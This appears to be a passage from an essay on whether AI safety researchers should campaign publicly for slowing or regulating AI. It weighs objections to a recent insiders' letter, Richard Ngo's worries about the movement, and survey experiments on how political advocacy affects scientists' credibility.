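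Others thought the appeals were mistaken, whatever their motives. ETV Bharat reported that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied in September that the industry did not need a general slowdown, and President Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI. Treasury Secretary Bessent argued that China would not pause. This is an objection to a unilateral slowdown, and the letter's signatories had accepted it by asking for an international effort.

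Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, thought the letter was too weak. Its first sentence describes a better future that is "not guaranteed". Soares compared this to engineers announcing that a bridge could greatly improve people's commutes while they disagree about whether its chance of collapsing is small or very large. He also complained that "emerging risks" could mean either today's security failures or the replacement of humanity.

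Thezvi agreed that the wording was ambiguous and thought it had to be, so that people with different fears could sign the same request. Lindblom would probably have approved of the compromise. Because of the ambiguity, though, legislators know that 1,224 insiders want tools for slowing AI but cannot tell how many of them expect a catastrophe without those tools.

### A political movement or a public duty

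In 2023 Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, described two futures for the AI safety community. In one, it becomes the place where the people who know most about advanced models exchange ideas, and it can supply competent staff when the public demands regulation. In the other, it comes to resemble the environmental movement. The community reaches more people but drives away many of the best researchers, exaggerates the risks of current models to win support, and opposes useful work. He compared such opposition to environmentalists' blocking of nuclear power. He worried that campaigning for a pause made the second future more likely.

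Ngo admitted that he had exaggerated both pictures, and he did not tell people to stop campaigning. One reader suggested the reverse could happen. The technical community might make steady progress but too slowly, while the movement might win legislation and large sums for research, as environmentalists did for clean energy. Neither Ngo's version nor the reader's is evidence of what will happen. Ngo's concern is strongest where campaigners have to judge research, because those who need the problem to look hopeless have a reason to dismiss a method that works.

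Another reader asked Ngo to make his job at OpenAI more prominent, and he did. The reader said they had become much more favourable to advertising after joining Google and had slowly lost that enthusiasm after leaving. By March 2025 Ngo himself was calling for more attention to politics, in a talk titled *Third-wave AI safety needs sociopolitical thinking*.

Bagiński and Buteau argued in *Safety researchers should take a public stance* that people who work at AI companies to reduce the danger, and who privately think the race is unacceptable, should say so in public and support a ban on artificial general intelligence. Otherwise, politicians may take their silence as a sign that the experts closest to the technology are content.

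A Google DeepMind researcher replied that a ban was not politically realistic, and that demanding one could reduce a person's influence inside the company. He would have been shocked if more than 50 of its employees had joined such a call. A critic answered that a dozen respected people at one company could make it easier for others to speak, and that elected officials had noticed the lack of such statements. The later letter drew far more than 50 signatures, but it made a request that opponents of a ban could also support, so it does not settle who was right.

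The same exchange suggests that outsiders should not read much into researchers' silence. The DeepMind researcher said that staff who say inflammatory things in interviews may lose permission to give them, and that company press offices often insist on the right to edit podcasts. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, a former OpenAI employee called the company's review of papers and blog posts an "enormous apparatus" and said that most comments from outside the research team were about appearances. Researchers who are allowed to discuss technical progress but not their fears will give a false impression even if everything they say is true, but they can at least avoid suggesting that the company has the danger under control.

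Campaigners also have to decide whom to recruit. After a violent attack that some opponents of AI had celebrated, Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argued that the AI safety community had sounded the alarm before building a broad coalition that could turn people's anger into political action. This is almost the opposite of Ngo's worry. If frightening forecasts reach the public anyway, researchers who avoid politics will leave other people to decide how the public responds.

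### Whether advocacy costs scientists trust

Experiments on how the public sees scientists in other fields give some idea of the risk to credibility. In *Does Engagement in Advocacy Hurt the Credibility of Scientists?*, John Kotcher and colleagues (2017) showed 1,235 American adults a Facebook post by an invented climate scientist. Each person saw one of six versions, which ranged from a report of recent evidence to a call for a specific policy. People found the scientist about equally credible in five of them, including one in which he called for limits on carbon dioxide from power stations. His credibility fell only when he called for more nuclear plants. Trust in climate scientists as a group did not differ between the versions.

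This suggests that the particular policy matters more than the act of advocating one. But participants read a single post by a stranger, so the experiment could not detect a loss of trust that builds up over years of campaigning.

In *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, Floyd Jiuyun Zhang (2023) found a much larger effect from supporting a candidate. After the journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president in 2020, Zhang randomly assigned 4,260 Americans to see information about either the endorsement or the journal's design. Trump supporters who learned of the endorsement trusted *Nature* much less and were less willing to read its articles about COVID-19 vaccines. They also trusted scientists in general somewhat less. Biden supporters' trust barely rose, and the endorsement changed few opinions of either candidate. However, a researcher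 who supports a safety bill might not provoke the same reaction as a journal that endorses a politician.

In a newer experiment on individual scientists, *Politicized Scientists* (2024), Eleonora Alabrese, Francesco Capozza and Prashant Garg showed invented academic profiles, with political posts modelled on real ones, to about 1,700 Americans. People found neutral scientists the most credible, and credibility fell further as the posts became more strongly left-wing or right-wing. These results concern party politics, and most people do not want scientists to stay out of policy altogether. Viktoria Cologna and colleagues surveyed almost 72,000 people in 68 countries and reported in 2025 that about half wanted scientists to be more involved in making policy.

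The experiments suggest that a safety researcher risks little by supporting a particular rule and considerably more by supporting a party. That could change if AI policy divides the parties as climate policy did, because supporting a rule would then look like supporting a side. There does not appear to be a comparable experiment on AI researchers. Unlike the invented climate scientist, many of them work for the companies they want governments to restrain. People might find them more credible for arguing against their employer's apparent interest, or less credible because they suspect a hidden interest.

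The experiments also tested ordinary citizens, while a researcher's assessment of Heron would mostly go to executives, officials and legislators. A more relevant experiment would show legislators' staff the same test results under the names of two assessors, one who had signed the July letter and one who had not, and ask how likely Heron was to be dangerous.
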